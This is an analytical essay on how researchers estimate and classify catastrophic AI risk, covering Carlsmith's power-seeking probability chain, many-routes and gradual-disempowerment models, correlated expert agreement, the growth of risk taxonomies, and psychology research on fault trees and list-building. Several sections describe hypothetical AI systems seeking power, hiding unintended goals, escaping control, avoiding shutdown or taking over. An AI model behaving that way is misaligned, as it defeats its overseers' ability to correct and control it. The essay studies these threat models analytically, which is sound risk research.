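Researchers disagree partly about the structure of the argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known version of the power-seeking argument in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. He divided the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

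| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
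| This grows until humanity has permanently lost its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Like the blackout chain in the first section, the table shows where two people disagree. Someone who thinks the off switch will always work should put the fourth or fifth figure near zero, while someone who doubts the technology should lower the first. That first premise looks much more likely to be true in 2026 than it did in 2021, and setting it to 100% raises the overall probability to 7.9%.

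The result is sensitive to small, consistent biases. If every figure is ten percentage points lower, the total falls to 1.6%. If every figure is ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the total is about 13%. Two analysts, one slightly too cautious throughout and the other slightly too alarmed, could thus reach totals that differ eightfold without any single estimate looking strange. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

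Critics also object that the number of steps in such a chain affects the final estimate. People who split an argument into many steps tend to give each a moderate probability, and moderate probabilities multiply to a small number. They may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they judge a later one. For example, if widely deployed systems were already seeking power and causing enormous damage, the chance of things getting even worse would be higher than it seems today.

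The product is too high if the chain leaves out a necessary condition, such as the system obtaining reliable control of physical resources, and too low as an estimate of the whole risk if it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepted the second point, calling the 5% a lower bound and adding a couple of percentage points for scenarios in which the premises don't hold.

### Many routes to the same end

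In work published in 2018, the researcher Kaj Sotala argued that the case for catastrophic AI risk doesn't depend on any single scenario, because an AI system could become powerful in several ways and come to act outside human control in several ways. It might improve itself rapidly, or gain influence slowly as people hand over more decisions. It might escape, or its owners might give it freedom because that is profitable.

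If route $i$ has probability $q_i$ of ending in catastrophe and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one does is one minus the chance that they all fail:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - q_i)$$

With five routes at 5% each, this gives $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. If a critic rules out one route entirely, the total falls only to about 19%. Adding routes to the list raises the total even if each one is unlikely, whereas adding conditions to Carlsmith's list lowers it.

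The formula overstates the total risk when routes share causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that safety methods and institutions fail across the board. If they do, each of the five routes has an independent 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and otherwise none has any chance. Each route still has a 5% probability overall, but the total is now 9.7% instead of 23%. If all five are the same route described in different ways, the total is 5%. Three of the five scenarios in the 2020 survey share a cause because they depend on AI systems having the wrong goals, so a reliable way to give AI systems the right goals would largely remove all three.

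Experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. "Catastrophe" here includes a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower bar than extinction. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because they did not ask about the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The only firm conclusion from the experts' averages is that the combined probability is at least 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities, which is the highest for any single risk.

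A list of routes can also hide missing steps, even if it gives each route a probability. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out its first argument as a sequence: people build systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems competent enough to gain power, so that AIs end up controlling the future. Estimating this argument's $q_i$ in the formula requires a probability for each step.

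*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and Goldstein, reverses the many-routes argument by classifying the ways humanity could survive. It reduces the case for extinction to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each survival story, one of these premises is false. Catastrophe requires every survival story to fail, so the probabilities of failure multiply, as in Carlsmith's chain. Analysts who know the same facts will therefore tend to estimate a higher probability of catastrophe if they list ways to die than if they list ways to survive.

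The two arguments are therefore less opposed than they look. A complete analysis would include several chains, multiply the probabilities along each one, and combine the results while allowing for shared causes. Carlsmith's 5% would be one $q_i$ among several. The real dispute is about how much probability the other chains deserve, and few of them have had as much scrutiny as Carlsmith's.

### Catastrophes without a single chain

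In several recent accounts, catastrophe builds up over time rather than starting with a power-seeking system or a single decisive event. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which AI replaces human labour and judgement, so governments and companies depend less on people's work, taxes and cooperation and have less reason to serve them. Institutions may then drift away from human interests without anyone intending it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

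Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a related account in which AI causes several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment. In this account, the harms would interact and become much worse than the sum of their separate effects, enough to cause an existential catastrophe or to be one. Bales aims to show only that this is plausible enough to investigate.

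Bales supports the second claim, which is the distinctive one, mainly by arguing that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with others. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. A series of emergencies can use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can shield themselves from the damage and so have less reason to stop it. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

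Suppose a country faces two crises, each with a 10% chance of overwhelming it. If they are unrelated, the chance that at least one overwhelms it is 19%. But if the country survives the first so weakened that the second has a 40% chance of overwhelming it, the total rises to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4$, or 46%. Shared causes lowered the total in the earlier example because each route's own probability stayed fixed, whereas here the first crisis raises the probability that the second overwhelms the country. An analyst therefore needs to know which kind of correlation is present before correcting for it.

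Whether these mechanisms are new depends partly on which part of the causal chain one compares. Bales describes three final outcomes, all familiar: extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of control to AI systems, and takeover by AI. The first two resemble the "shrieks" and "whimpers" on Bostrom's 2002 list, and the third is the outcome in Carlsmith's argument. Bales gives no independent argument for takeover, only reasons why a society already in crisis would be easier to take over. In Carlsmith's table, those reasons would mostly raise the probability of the fifth premise.

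A better test is whether a safeguard that stops the older mechanism would also stop the new one. Suppose engineers learn to make every AI system do exactly what its owner wants. Carlsmith's third premise would then fail, and so would his argument. But gradual disempowerment could still happen, because companies that replace people with obedient machines would still outcompete those that don't, and governments would still need their citizens less. By this test, gradual disempowerment is a different mechanism from power-seeking.

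It is not entirely new, though. The 2020 survey already included a slow loss of influence to systems that pursue measurable goals, and both threat models in DeepMind's interaction column describe something similar. Bales cites one of these threat models, from 2019, alongside Kulveit and Kasirzadeh when explaining how society could lose control without a takeover. The newer work mostly adds detail about why institutions stop serving people and why nobody manages to intervene. The accumulative and polycrisis accounts are even more alike. Bales calls them complementary, with different framings and evidence, and a database that listed them separately would probably count the same mechanism twice.

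The count also depends on how finely a writer divides the subject, as it does with Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios. Bales requires only that the division into harms be natural and useful. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and finds the categories in writing on catastrophic AI risk "fairly subjective".

### Agreement without independence

The clearest agreement about mechanisms is among alignment researchers, many of whom expect a system with unintended goals to seek power and conceal it. How much this should persuade an outsider depends on how independently they reached it. If $n$ people's errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average opinion is about as informative as that of

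$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of people is worth more than two.

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 language models. Kauk also asked them to choose the likeliest cause of an existential catastrophe from the four groups of Hendrycks and colleagues, and 221 of the models chose rogue AI in most of their runs. The middle 90% of the models' risk estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk considers the models' answers unlikely to be independent judgements, since they plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys,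 experts or forecasters. The near-unanimity on rogue AI reflects the models' training data and how developers trained them, so it adds almost nothing to the case for that mechanism.

Human communities can produce a milder version of the same effect. In Field's survey, the safety researchers were much firmer than the academics in rejecting the idea that people can always turn AI off, averaging 1.29 against the academics' 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 5. But most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. All nine of their reported averages are multiples of one seventh, so the group probably had seven members. A critic of the 2026 summit survey similarly complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas and had given them memos promoting human takeover as a priority. An organiser replied that attendees'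 votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably responded to the survey before reading the memos.

Shared views can also come from shared knowledge. Field found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals have the same reasons to seek resources and avoid being shut down. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether the argument persuades most people who study it or whether the people who study it are those who already find it persuasive.

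Outside this community there is much less agreement. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a "fragmented discourse". Many authors linked the danger to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, which the DeepMind consensus doesn't require. Few discussed the infrastructure, companies and politics that any such future would depend on. Bareis and colleagues are openly critical of the subject, and their search left out the reports and forum posts where alignment researchers do much of their work. Still, the contrast with DeepMind's result suggests that a review's findings depend heavily on whose writing it includes.

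Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute are conducting a broader, systematic review of existential threat models, described in *Solving the Right Problem*. The review draws on academic databases and the Alignment Forum, where much of the informal debate takes place. The three organisations say the field still lacks a consolidated overview, and they hope to move researchers towards consensus. Any agreement they find would be more informative if researchers wrote down their own chains of events leading to catastrophe, with probabilities, before seeing anyone else's.

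## What authors and institutions gain from a longer list

People who disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe could argue about the mechanism, but many of them publish another list instead. One explanation is that lists pay, whether or not they bring anyone closer to a mechanism. That explanation bundles together five claims:

- A new framework earns its authors a publication and citations, while reusing an old one does not.
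- Consultation lengthens a list, because participants ask for their own concern to go in and seldom ask for someone else's to come out.
- Officials and auditors get the blame for a risk they left out, but not for a line nobody needed.
- Firms sell assessments built on their own classification.
- A broad list holds together groups that worry about different things.

All five claims are partly about motives, and authors don't say in a paper that they wrote it to be cited. Outsiders can observe only the patterns such motives would produce, and most of these patterns also have an innocent explanation. The evidence is much better for some of the claims than for others.

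### Finding a gap in the literature

If new frameworks earn credit and old ones don't, authors are likely to keep presenting new taxonomies as filling a gap, even when they think there are too many already. Several recent papers do this. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), from the MIT team behind the risk repository, criticises "reinvention and duplication" among frameworks for reducing AI risk and responds with another taxonomy. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) uses a new "unified" taxonomy to reconcile an international standard, an American framework and the EU's AI Act. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) praises the benefits of a standardized taxonomy but adds its own, sorting more than 66 types of harm into 11 categories to address "a critical gap in the literature".

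La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) worked harder than most to demonstrate the gap they set out to fill. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* covers AI agents in the workplace, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. They had a language model write up to five risk scenarios for each of 2,078 job tasks described in a US government database, which produced 8,356 scenarios. They added 233 real incidents and failures, sorted everything into a published taxonomy of generative AI risks, and created new categories for whatever didn't fit. The result has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

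To show what was new, the team looked for each of its 15 categories in ten earlier classifications and recorded a full match, a partial match or no match. "Discriminatory outcomes" had a full match in nine of the ten. "Operational failures" and "strategic failures" had no full matches. The first was missing from eight of the classifications and the second from seven.

This comparison only measures the older frameworks against the new one, so it can't show what the new one lacks by their standards. The team that built the new taxonomy also decides what counts as a match. Almost any new taxonomy would pass this test. If two authors each divided their own specialty finely and everything else coarsely, each would correctly find gaps in the other's work.

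In a better test from the same paper, 26 workers each classified five risk scenarios with three taxonomies, and could answer "no good fit". They found a category for 127 of the 130 scenarios with the new taxonomy, and for 125 and 126 with the two older ones. So the gaps rarely stopped anyone from classifying a workplace risk.

A category can fit without being informative, though. With the MIT taxonomy, 52% of the answers fell into one broad domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", and a doctor in the study complained that it emphasised the technical failure rather than the danger to patients. The objection is fair, but it applies less to the generative AI taxonomy that La Malfa and colleagues extended. The workers rated the new taxonomy 5.75 out of 7 for ease of use and the one it extends 5.46. In head-to-head comparisons, the new one came out ahead 54 times, behind 30 times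 and level 46 times. The improvement is real but small, much smaller than a reader would expect from the table of gaps alone.

This case also counts against the strict form of the claim, because La Malfa and colleagues reused an earlier taxonomy and still published a paper. But their paper extended that taxonomy and gave the extension its own name and set of categories. The MIT repository favours the same behaviour, since it admits only documents with a classification of their own.

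Golpayegani and colleagues observe that most AI risk taxonomies have appeared as research papers, without the linked-data formats that would let other people's software use them. Such taxonomies are easy to cite but awkward to reuse, as one would expect if authors were rewarded for citations. However, preparing linked data is tedious, specialised work, and many authors may not know how to do it.

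A new taxonomy can be useful even when its categories turn out to be familiar. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a taxonomy of AI harms from Reddit posts and deliberately ignored existing ones. When compared with earlier categories, it had recovered the well-documented harms that arise when people interact with AI, but it had missed some wider concerns, such as the concentration of power, because too few posts mentioned them. Because the taxonomy was built independently, the overlap is evidence that some of the categories are stable. Authors who copy from one another can't provide that evidence.

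### How a list grew at Berkeley

The best-documented case of consultation comes from the University of California, Berkeley. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become "intolerable". In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise companies and governments on where to set these thresholds. They first had to decide which risks to include.

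They held a roundtable in Berkeley on 12 November 2024 and published a first draft the same month. Its categories covered malicious uses, defined by what a model can do, and left out other kinds of unacceptable impact. They collected comments on the draft at an online workshop on 16 December and by email. People from universities, companies, civil society and government took part in the two events.

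The February 2025 version is much broader, with eight categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy; persuasion and manipulation; deception; toxicity; discrimination; and socioeconomic disruption. The last two differ most from the draft's approach because they need neither an attacker nor an especially capable model. This version's definition of intolerable risk includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms".

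Raman and colleagues write that the feedback "greatly influenced" the revision, so the link between consultation and a longer list is documented in this case. They also give a substantive reason for the change. They had come to think that the most likely harm would build up gradually as AI systems spread through critical areas of life, for example through large-scale discrimination or automation with nothing done to soften its effects, and that focusing on advanced capabilities would distract from this. For a reader who finds that argument convincing, it is enough to explain the extra categories.

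Other details complicate the case. The team also cites the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came out three days after the workshop, so the participants were not the only influence. The team left environmental damage out of scope, though it defends the subject's importance in a footnote. Its account of the revision doesn't count who asked for what, so readers can't use it to confirm that participants asked for additions and never for cuts.

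Consultation could lengthen a list even if nobody made an unreasonable request. Suppose 30 people comment on a draft, and each has a 5% chance of caring strongly about some item. If one request is enough to put the item in, the chance that it goes in is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

If one objection is enough to keep an item on the list, a proposal to cut it has only a 21% chance of succeeding. Under majority rule, the same item would almost never make the list. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the length of a list may depend more on how its editors handle comments than on what the participants believe. Giving each participant a fixed number of votes could instead make the list shorter.

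### The universal taxonomy that Berkeley gave up

Raman and colleagues began with a more ambitious aim, to repair the "incoherence" in how people classify AI harms. They tried to compile the existing taxonomies exhaustively and to choose risks from existing collections, including the MIT repository. They then "abandoned the search for an elusive universal taxonomy" and worked from an initial set of categories that they did not claim was complete.

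They defend this as more than a retreat, drawing on a sociological theory of risk that distinguishes the source of a danger, the thing it endangers and the person making the judgement. When a model makes up facts, its developer sees a threat to sales and the brand. A company building a product on the model worries that it can't correct the problem without knowing more about the training data. A user may come to rely on false answers, and a news organisation worries that the public will stop trusting what it reads. These parties would write different lists of risks, and none of them would be mistaken.

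The observation is right, but it doesn't justify several taxonomies, which can hide the fact that the parties share a problem. All four describe the same hazard, and they differ over what harm it eventually causes and who suffers it. One list with separate columns for hazard, harm and victim could hold all four descriptions. Four short threat models that start from the same fault would be better, because they would also show which of the harms a single fix would prevent.

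Raman and colleagues acknowledge the "immense benefits" of a standard taxonomy for comparing risk assessments, and ask only that it reflect national, cultural and organisational attitudes as well as the literature. They also found that American, European and British policy documents list similar outcomes under different names.

Differences between companies' lists are especially a problem for thresholds, which Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes as one of the only barriers between the development of truly dangerous models and their release. If each company picks its own categories, thresholds differ from company to company, and a company can pass its own test by leaving out the category in which its model would fail.

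### Blame, clients and coalitions

The claim about blame has a simple logic. Let $p$ be the chance that a risk materialises, $B$ the blame an official would then face for having left it out, and $c$ the trouble of adding a line. A self-protecting official includes the risk whenever

$$p \times B > c$$

If being blamed for omitting a risk would be a thousand times worse for an author than the trouble of adding it, the author will include any risk with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. Most of the burden of a long list falls on its readers, so the author doesn't take it into account.

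If this is right, lists will be long where adding an entry creates no work for the author and short where it does. AI companies' practice is consistent with that. According to *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, many developers keep a comprehensive policy covering a broad spectrum of risks and a separate framework that adds scrutiny for only the most severe. But the Forum's explanation is that ordinary risk management may be inadequate for extreme risks, a reason unrelated to blame. A direct test would need cases in which officials suffered for omitting a risk, or drafts showing that they added entries out of caution. Without such evidence, this claim is the least documented of the five, though it is also the most plausible.

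Officials who add risks to a list because they fear blame for omissions may be doing roughly what the public would want, since an overlooked risk can harm the public far more than an unnecessary entry. The incentive does damage only when the list gets too long for anyone to act on, or when officials add a risk instead of working out what to do about it.

Firms that sell assessments have a more visible interest. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) object that at least 74 taxonomies already fragment the field, then present their auditing firm's own. The firm reserves for its own use most of the rules for turning test results into grades. They are open about this commercial arrangement, but it is an inference that the business model made the taxonomy longer or kept the firm from adopting someone else's. The firm has mapped its categories to 18 other frameworks,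 which makes it easier for clients to compare auditors or leave. Credo AI's use of the MIT repository also shows that a firm can sell services based on shared categories.

If the last claim, about coalitions, is right, mixed groups will ask for broader lists and avoid ranking the items, since a ranking would put some members' concerns below others'. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes a meeting that partly fits this prediction. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 people from companies, universities, civil society and government to discuss safety and open AI models. The participants came from fields with different vocabularies, including "trust and safety", which developed around online platforms, and "responsible AI". The report recommends five research priorities, including "expanded harm taxonomies".

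It is hard to show that the broad list held this group together, because the participants also shared a commitment to openness. The organisers had started from that commitment, which an earlier open letter with more than 1,800 signatures had already expressed. François and colleagues also argue that existing frameworks leave out risks that matter to the communities AI affects most. If that is true, a mixed group produces a longer list because its members know about more kinds of harm. Either explanation would account for the same list. One way to test them would be to ask the group to cut the list by half, which would be harder for a coalition that depended on including everyone than for a group that had only pooled its knowledge.

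### Eighty-four sets of principles

AI ethics went through a similar boom a few years earlier. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents of principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. Only nine came from academic and research institutions, so academic credit can't explain most of these documents.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, suggested another motive in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019). He argued that the flood of documents pressed companies and public bodies to issue their own declarations "for fear of appearing to be left behind". With so many principles on offer, an organisation could also pick the ones that justified what it was already doing. Floridi was well placed to see this, but he was reporting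 an impression and did not measure motives. Jobin and colleagues did not measure them either, but infer from the efforts of so many organisations that they had a strong interest in shaping AI ethics to suit their own priorities.

The content of the documents is easier to measure. Jobin and colleagues sorted it into 11 principles. None appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half:

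| Principle | Documents |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

Solidarity, the rarest principle, appeared in six documents. Based on the full set of counts, the average document contains 5.3 of the 11 principles. Two documents picked at random share about 3.3, compared with 2.5 if each had drawn its principles by chance. That margin is wider than the one for AI risk lists, which share 3.1 compared with 2.6 by chance. However, broad categories make agreement look better, and these are broad, since only 11 principles cover the whole of ethics.

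Jobin and colleagues also found that documents with the same headings differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. "Transparency" could mean that companies should publish source code, disclose how they used data, or merely disclose that they were using AI. Floridi, by contrast, thought much of the diversity was in wording rather than content. The two findings are compatible if Floridi's is about the principles and Jobin's is about what people should do to satisfy them. AI risk lists show a similar split between categories and mechanisms.

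### Psychology's toothbrush problem

Psychologists have studied the same habit in their own field for longer, and with better data. In psychology, a construct is a property that researchers infer rather than observe, such as job satisfaction, and a measure is the questionnaire or test they use to infer it. Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) combined two American Psychological Association databases covering 30 years in *A Fragmented Field*. They found that researchers publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year and rarely use most of the measures, and they found no trend towards a common set.

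An old joke in psychology compares measures to toothbrushes, because nobody wants to use anyone else's. In *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) report that most measures are used only once or twice, and that 19 different tests are called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire". They blame researchers who "promote their own brands", but also the difficulty of finding a suitable measure in such a large literature.

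Their index of fragmentation could be applied to AI taxonomies. If measure $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all uses, and $N$ measures are in use, then

$$E = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln N}$$

The index is 1 when every measure gets equal use and falls towards 0 as a few dominate. If one of ten measures gets 91% of the use and the others get 1% each, the index is 0.22. Elson and colleagues first reported that psychology was becoming more fragmented. In a correction the following year, they said they had normalised the index wrongly and that fragmentation had stayed fairly constant. Anvari and colleagues, whose team includes all four of them, again report a trend towards more fragmentation. Both analyses therefore agree that the field is not converging, but it is less certain whether fragmentation is increasing.

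Calculating the same index for AI risk taxonomies would test the publication claim far better than counting their entries. This would require counting how often later projects use each framework to classify something, excluding projects that only cite it. The MIT team built on both Yampolskiy's and Weidinger's frameworks, but these examples can't show whether such reuse is common.

The best evidence that rewards play a part comes from research on workplace aggression. Between 1999 and 2008, psychologists introduced "incivility", "abusive supervision", "social undermining" and "workplace ostracism" as separate constructs. *Read My Lips* (Bowling, Sessa and colleagues, 2025) points out that the questionnaires for these overlap heavily, and that several forms of workplace aggression are related to job satisfaction and health in much the same way. Researchers had documented the redundancy more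 than a decade earlier and had the statistical tools to sort it out, but they did little about it. If confusion were the only cause, publishing the evidence should have helped more.

Bowling and colleagues suggest that new ideas are rewarded, while a researcher who shows that two constructs are the same may offend colleagues who built careers on them. Promotion committees look at citation counts, and a paper that introduces a construct can collect thousands. But they call this only a plausible explanation, and they list others that involve no self-interest. Separate teams may respond to the same change in society without knowing of one another, and disciplines that don't read each other's journals may name the same thing twice. Both could easily happen in AI risk, where computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and security analysts all write lists.

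Proliferation can also come before agreement. Personality researchers spent decades naming traits such as "dependability", "prudence" and "will to achieve" before they merged these and others into conscientiousness, one of the five factors in the now-standard model. *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* (Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues, 2024) defends the variety itself. Psychologists have more tests of general mental ability than of almost anything else, and the similar results across these tests give them good reason, which a single test could not, to think that all of the tests measure something real.

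That defence only partly applies to AI risk. Psychologists can give the same people two questionnaires and check whether the answers correlate, which is how they found that prudence and dependability belong together. Nobody can do this with two kinds of AI catastrophe. The nearest substitute is to ask whether one safeguard would stop both, which requires a mechanism for each. Without mechanisms, AI risk researchers can keep naming risks, as personality researchers named traits, but they can't use this test to decide which names to merge.

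### Different lists for different users

Iliescu and colleagues also argue that a measure has to suit the people and the purpose it is for. The same is true of risk lists, and this is the best reply to the incentive explanation as a whole. A hospital buying an AI system, a regulator drafting a rule and a laboratory testing a new model make different decisions. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a taxonomy whose creators wrote it for the general public because they found existing ones too hard for anyone but researchers and policymakers. La Malfa and colleagues can make a similar case for their taxonomy. The doctor who disliked the MIT categories found that the workplace taxonomy captured how prescribing the wrong medicine would affect a patient.

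People who keep records of AI incidents have an equally practical need for more than one taxonomy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that some taxonomies classify incidents by cause and others by harm. Merging the two would work poorly both for an engineer trying to prevent a repeat, who needs the first kind, and for an official counting injuries, who needs the second.

If lists varied mainly because users' needs differ, lists written for the same users and purpose should grow more alike, and authors should say whom their lists are for. Ethics guidelines are often unclear about their audience. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 13 named no audience and another 27 addressed several groups. Organisations addressed 24 to their own staff or members, which is a better reason for writing a separate list, though not necessarily for using different words.

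Risk lists can serve different users and still be linked to one another. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, hosts several taxonomies, so a reader can look at the same events by cause or by harm. A new risk list could also show where each of its entries belongs in an older scheme, and where each of the older entries belongs in the new list.

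## Why items are added more easily than removed

Lists would probably grow even if authors gained no citations, clients or protection from blame by lengthening them. People underrate risks that a list omits, they tend to look for things to add before things to remove, and hardly any event can prove an entry wrong. AI systems have also changed, so even a disinterested author has new dangers to describe.

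### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments the three psychologists published in 1978 on whether people notice when branches are missing. Their tree showed why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

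One group saw the full tree, while two others saw trees missing three of the six named branches. The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities. A student who allowed for the missing branches should have moved those branches' share into "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

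| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share needed to match the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the second group of students, the share assigned to "other" should have grown sixfold, but it didn't even double. The students gave most of the missing share to the branches still listed, such as the battery, which rose from 26% to 43%.

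Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to omissions as the students, which is a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree, although the groups of mechanics were too small for this difference to be strong evidence. Still, the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing. In a second study with the same result, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely.

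This is the best psychological argument for long lists. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category makes a short list logically complete, but readers will probably give it too little weight. Respondents to the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers may have done the same when they gave "something else" a median of 20%. They might well have given more to the scenarios they had in mind if the organisers had named them.

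The 46.8%, however, comes from other students' estimates, not from garage records, so the experiment shows that the two groups were inconsistent but not which was closer to the truth. Students with the pruned tree may have forgotten about the ignition, or students with the full tree may have overrated it because they saw it named.

### Splitting a risk makes it look bigger

Splitting an item on a list can make a risk seem more important. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) found that when a single branch was presented as two, people judged the two together to be more important than the original. Adding detail to the branches without splitting them made little difference. The number of separate items a reader sees seems to matter more than the amount of text.

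Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description $A$ has a level of support $s(A)$, roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of $A$ rather than its alternative $B$ is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

If someone splits $A$ into two parts that exclude each other, $A_1$ and $A_2$, the parts together have at least as much support as the whole:

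$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

If "an AI-assisted cyberattack causes a disaster" has a support of 2 and "no such disaster happens" has a support of 8, the judged probability of a disaster is 20%. If the first description is then split into attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, each with a support of 1, the judged probability rises to 3 out of 11, or 27%, although nobody has learned anything about cyberattacks. These figures are invented, but the experiments confirm the direction of the effect.

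Splitting the alternative to an event into separate possibilities has also been found to lower the event's judged probability, so an author who describes five separate ways of stopping a cyberattack will make the disaster look less likely. This widens the gap in estimated risk between analysts who list ways to die and those who list ways to survive.

The effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, so survey organisers could ask how often something would happen in 100 cases. This would not fully solve the problem, because the fault-tree question already took this form and people still neglected the missing branches.

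The number of entries on an AI risk is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In the April 2025 edition of *The AI risk repository*, 26% of entries concern AI system safety, failures and limitations, and 4% concern misinformation. Because authors divide some subjects more finely than others, this difference is not evidence that the first domain is more dangerous, though it may well be. Expert ratings have a similar weakness. If a survey split the repository's subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm into three and asked experts for the probability of each, their three answers would probably add up to more than their answer for the undivided subdomain.

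Simply publicising a remote risk can also make it seem more likely, because people tend to judge an event as probable if they can easily imagine it. Slovic and colleagues give the example of leading recombinant DNA researchers who drew attention to the remote possibility that newly created organisms might escape, and soon regretted doing so. People went on to debate ever scarier scenarios and lost sight of how hypothetical the danger was.

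A risk omitted from a list gets too little weight, and a risk split into many items may get too much. To guard against both errors, an analyst can use a long list to search for dangers but estimate the probability of each broad group before dividing it. If the probabilities of the parts then add up to much more than that of the group, at least one of the estimates needs rechecking.

### Nobody looks for the entry to cut

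People revising a list may also fail to think of removing anything. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments on this habit. In one task, people had to stabilise an unsteady Lego platform. According to UVA Darden's *add value through subtraction*, 59% bought extra bricks, although removing a single brick would have worked. Outside the laboratory, the researchers found that when a new university president asked for ideas to improve the university, only 11% of the responses proposed removing an existing rule, practice or programme.

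People found more useful removals when the task mentioned that removal was possible, when they had several attempts, or when they were less distracted. This suggests that many of them would have been willing to remove something if they had thought of it.

The basic finding has held up so far. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, a record of replications, lists one attempt, by Fillon and colleagues in 2022, and rates it a success. Participants produced 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for removing something. These counts alone don't show whether people overlooked removals or considered them and preferred to add. The original experiments with hints are better evidence on that point.

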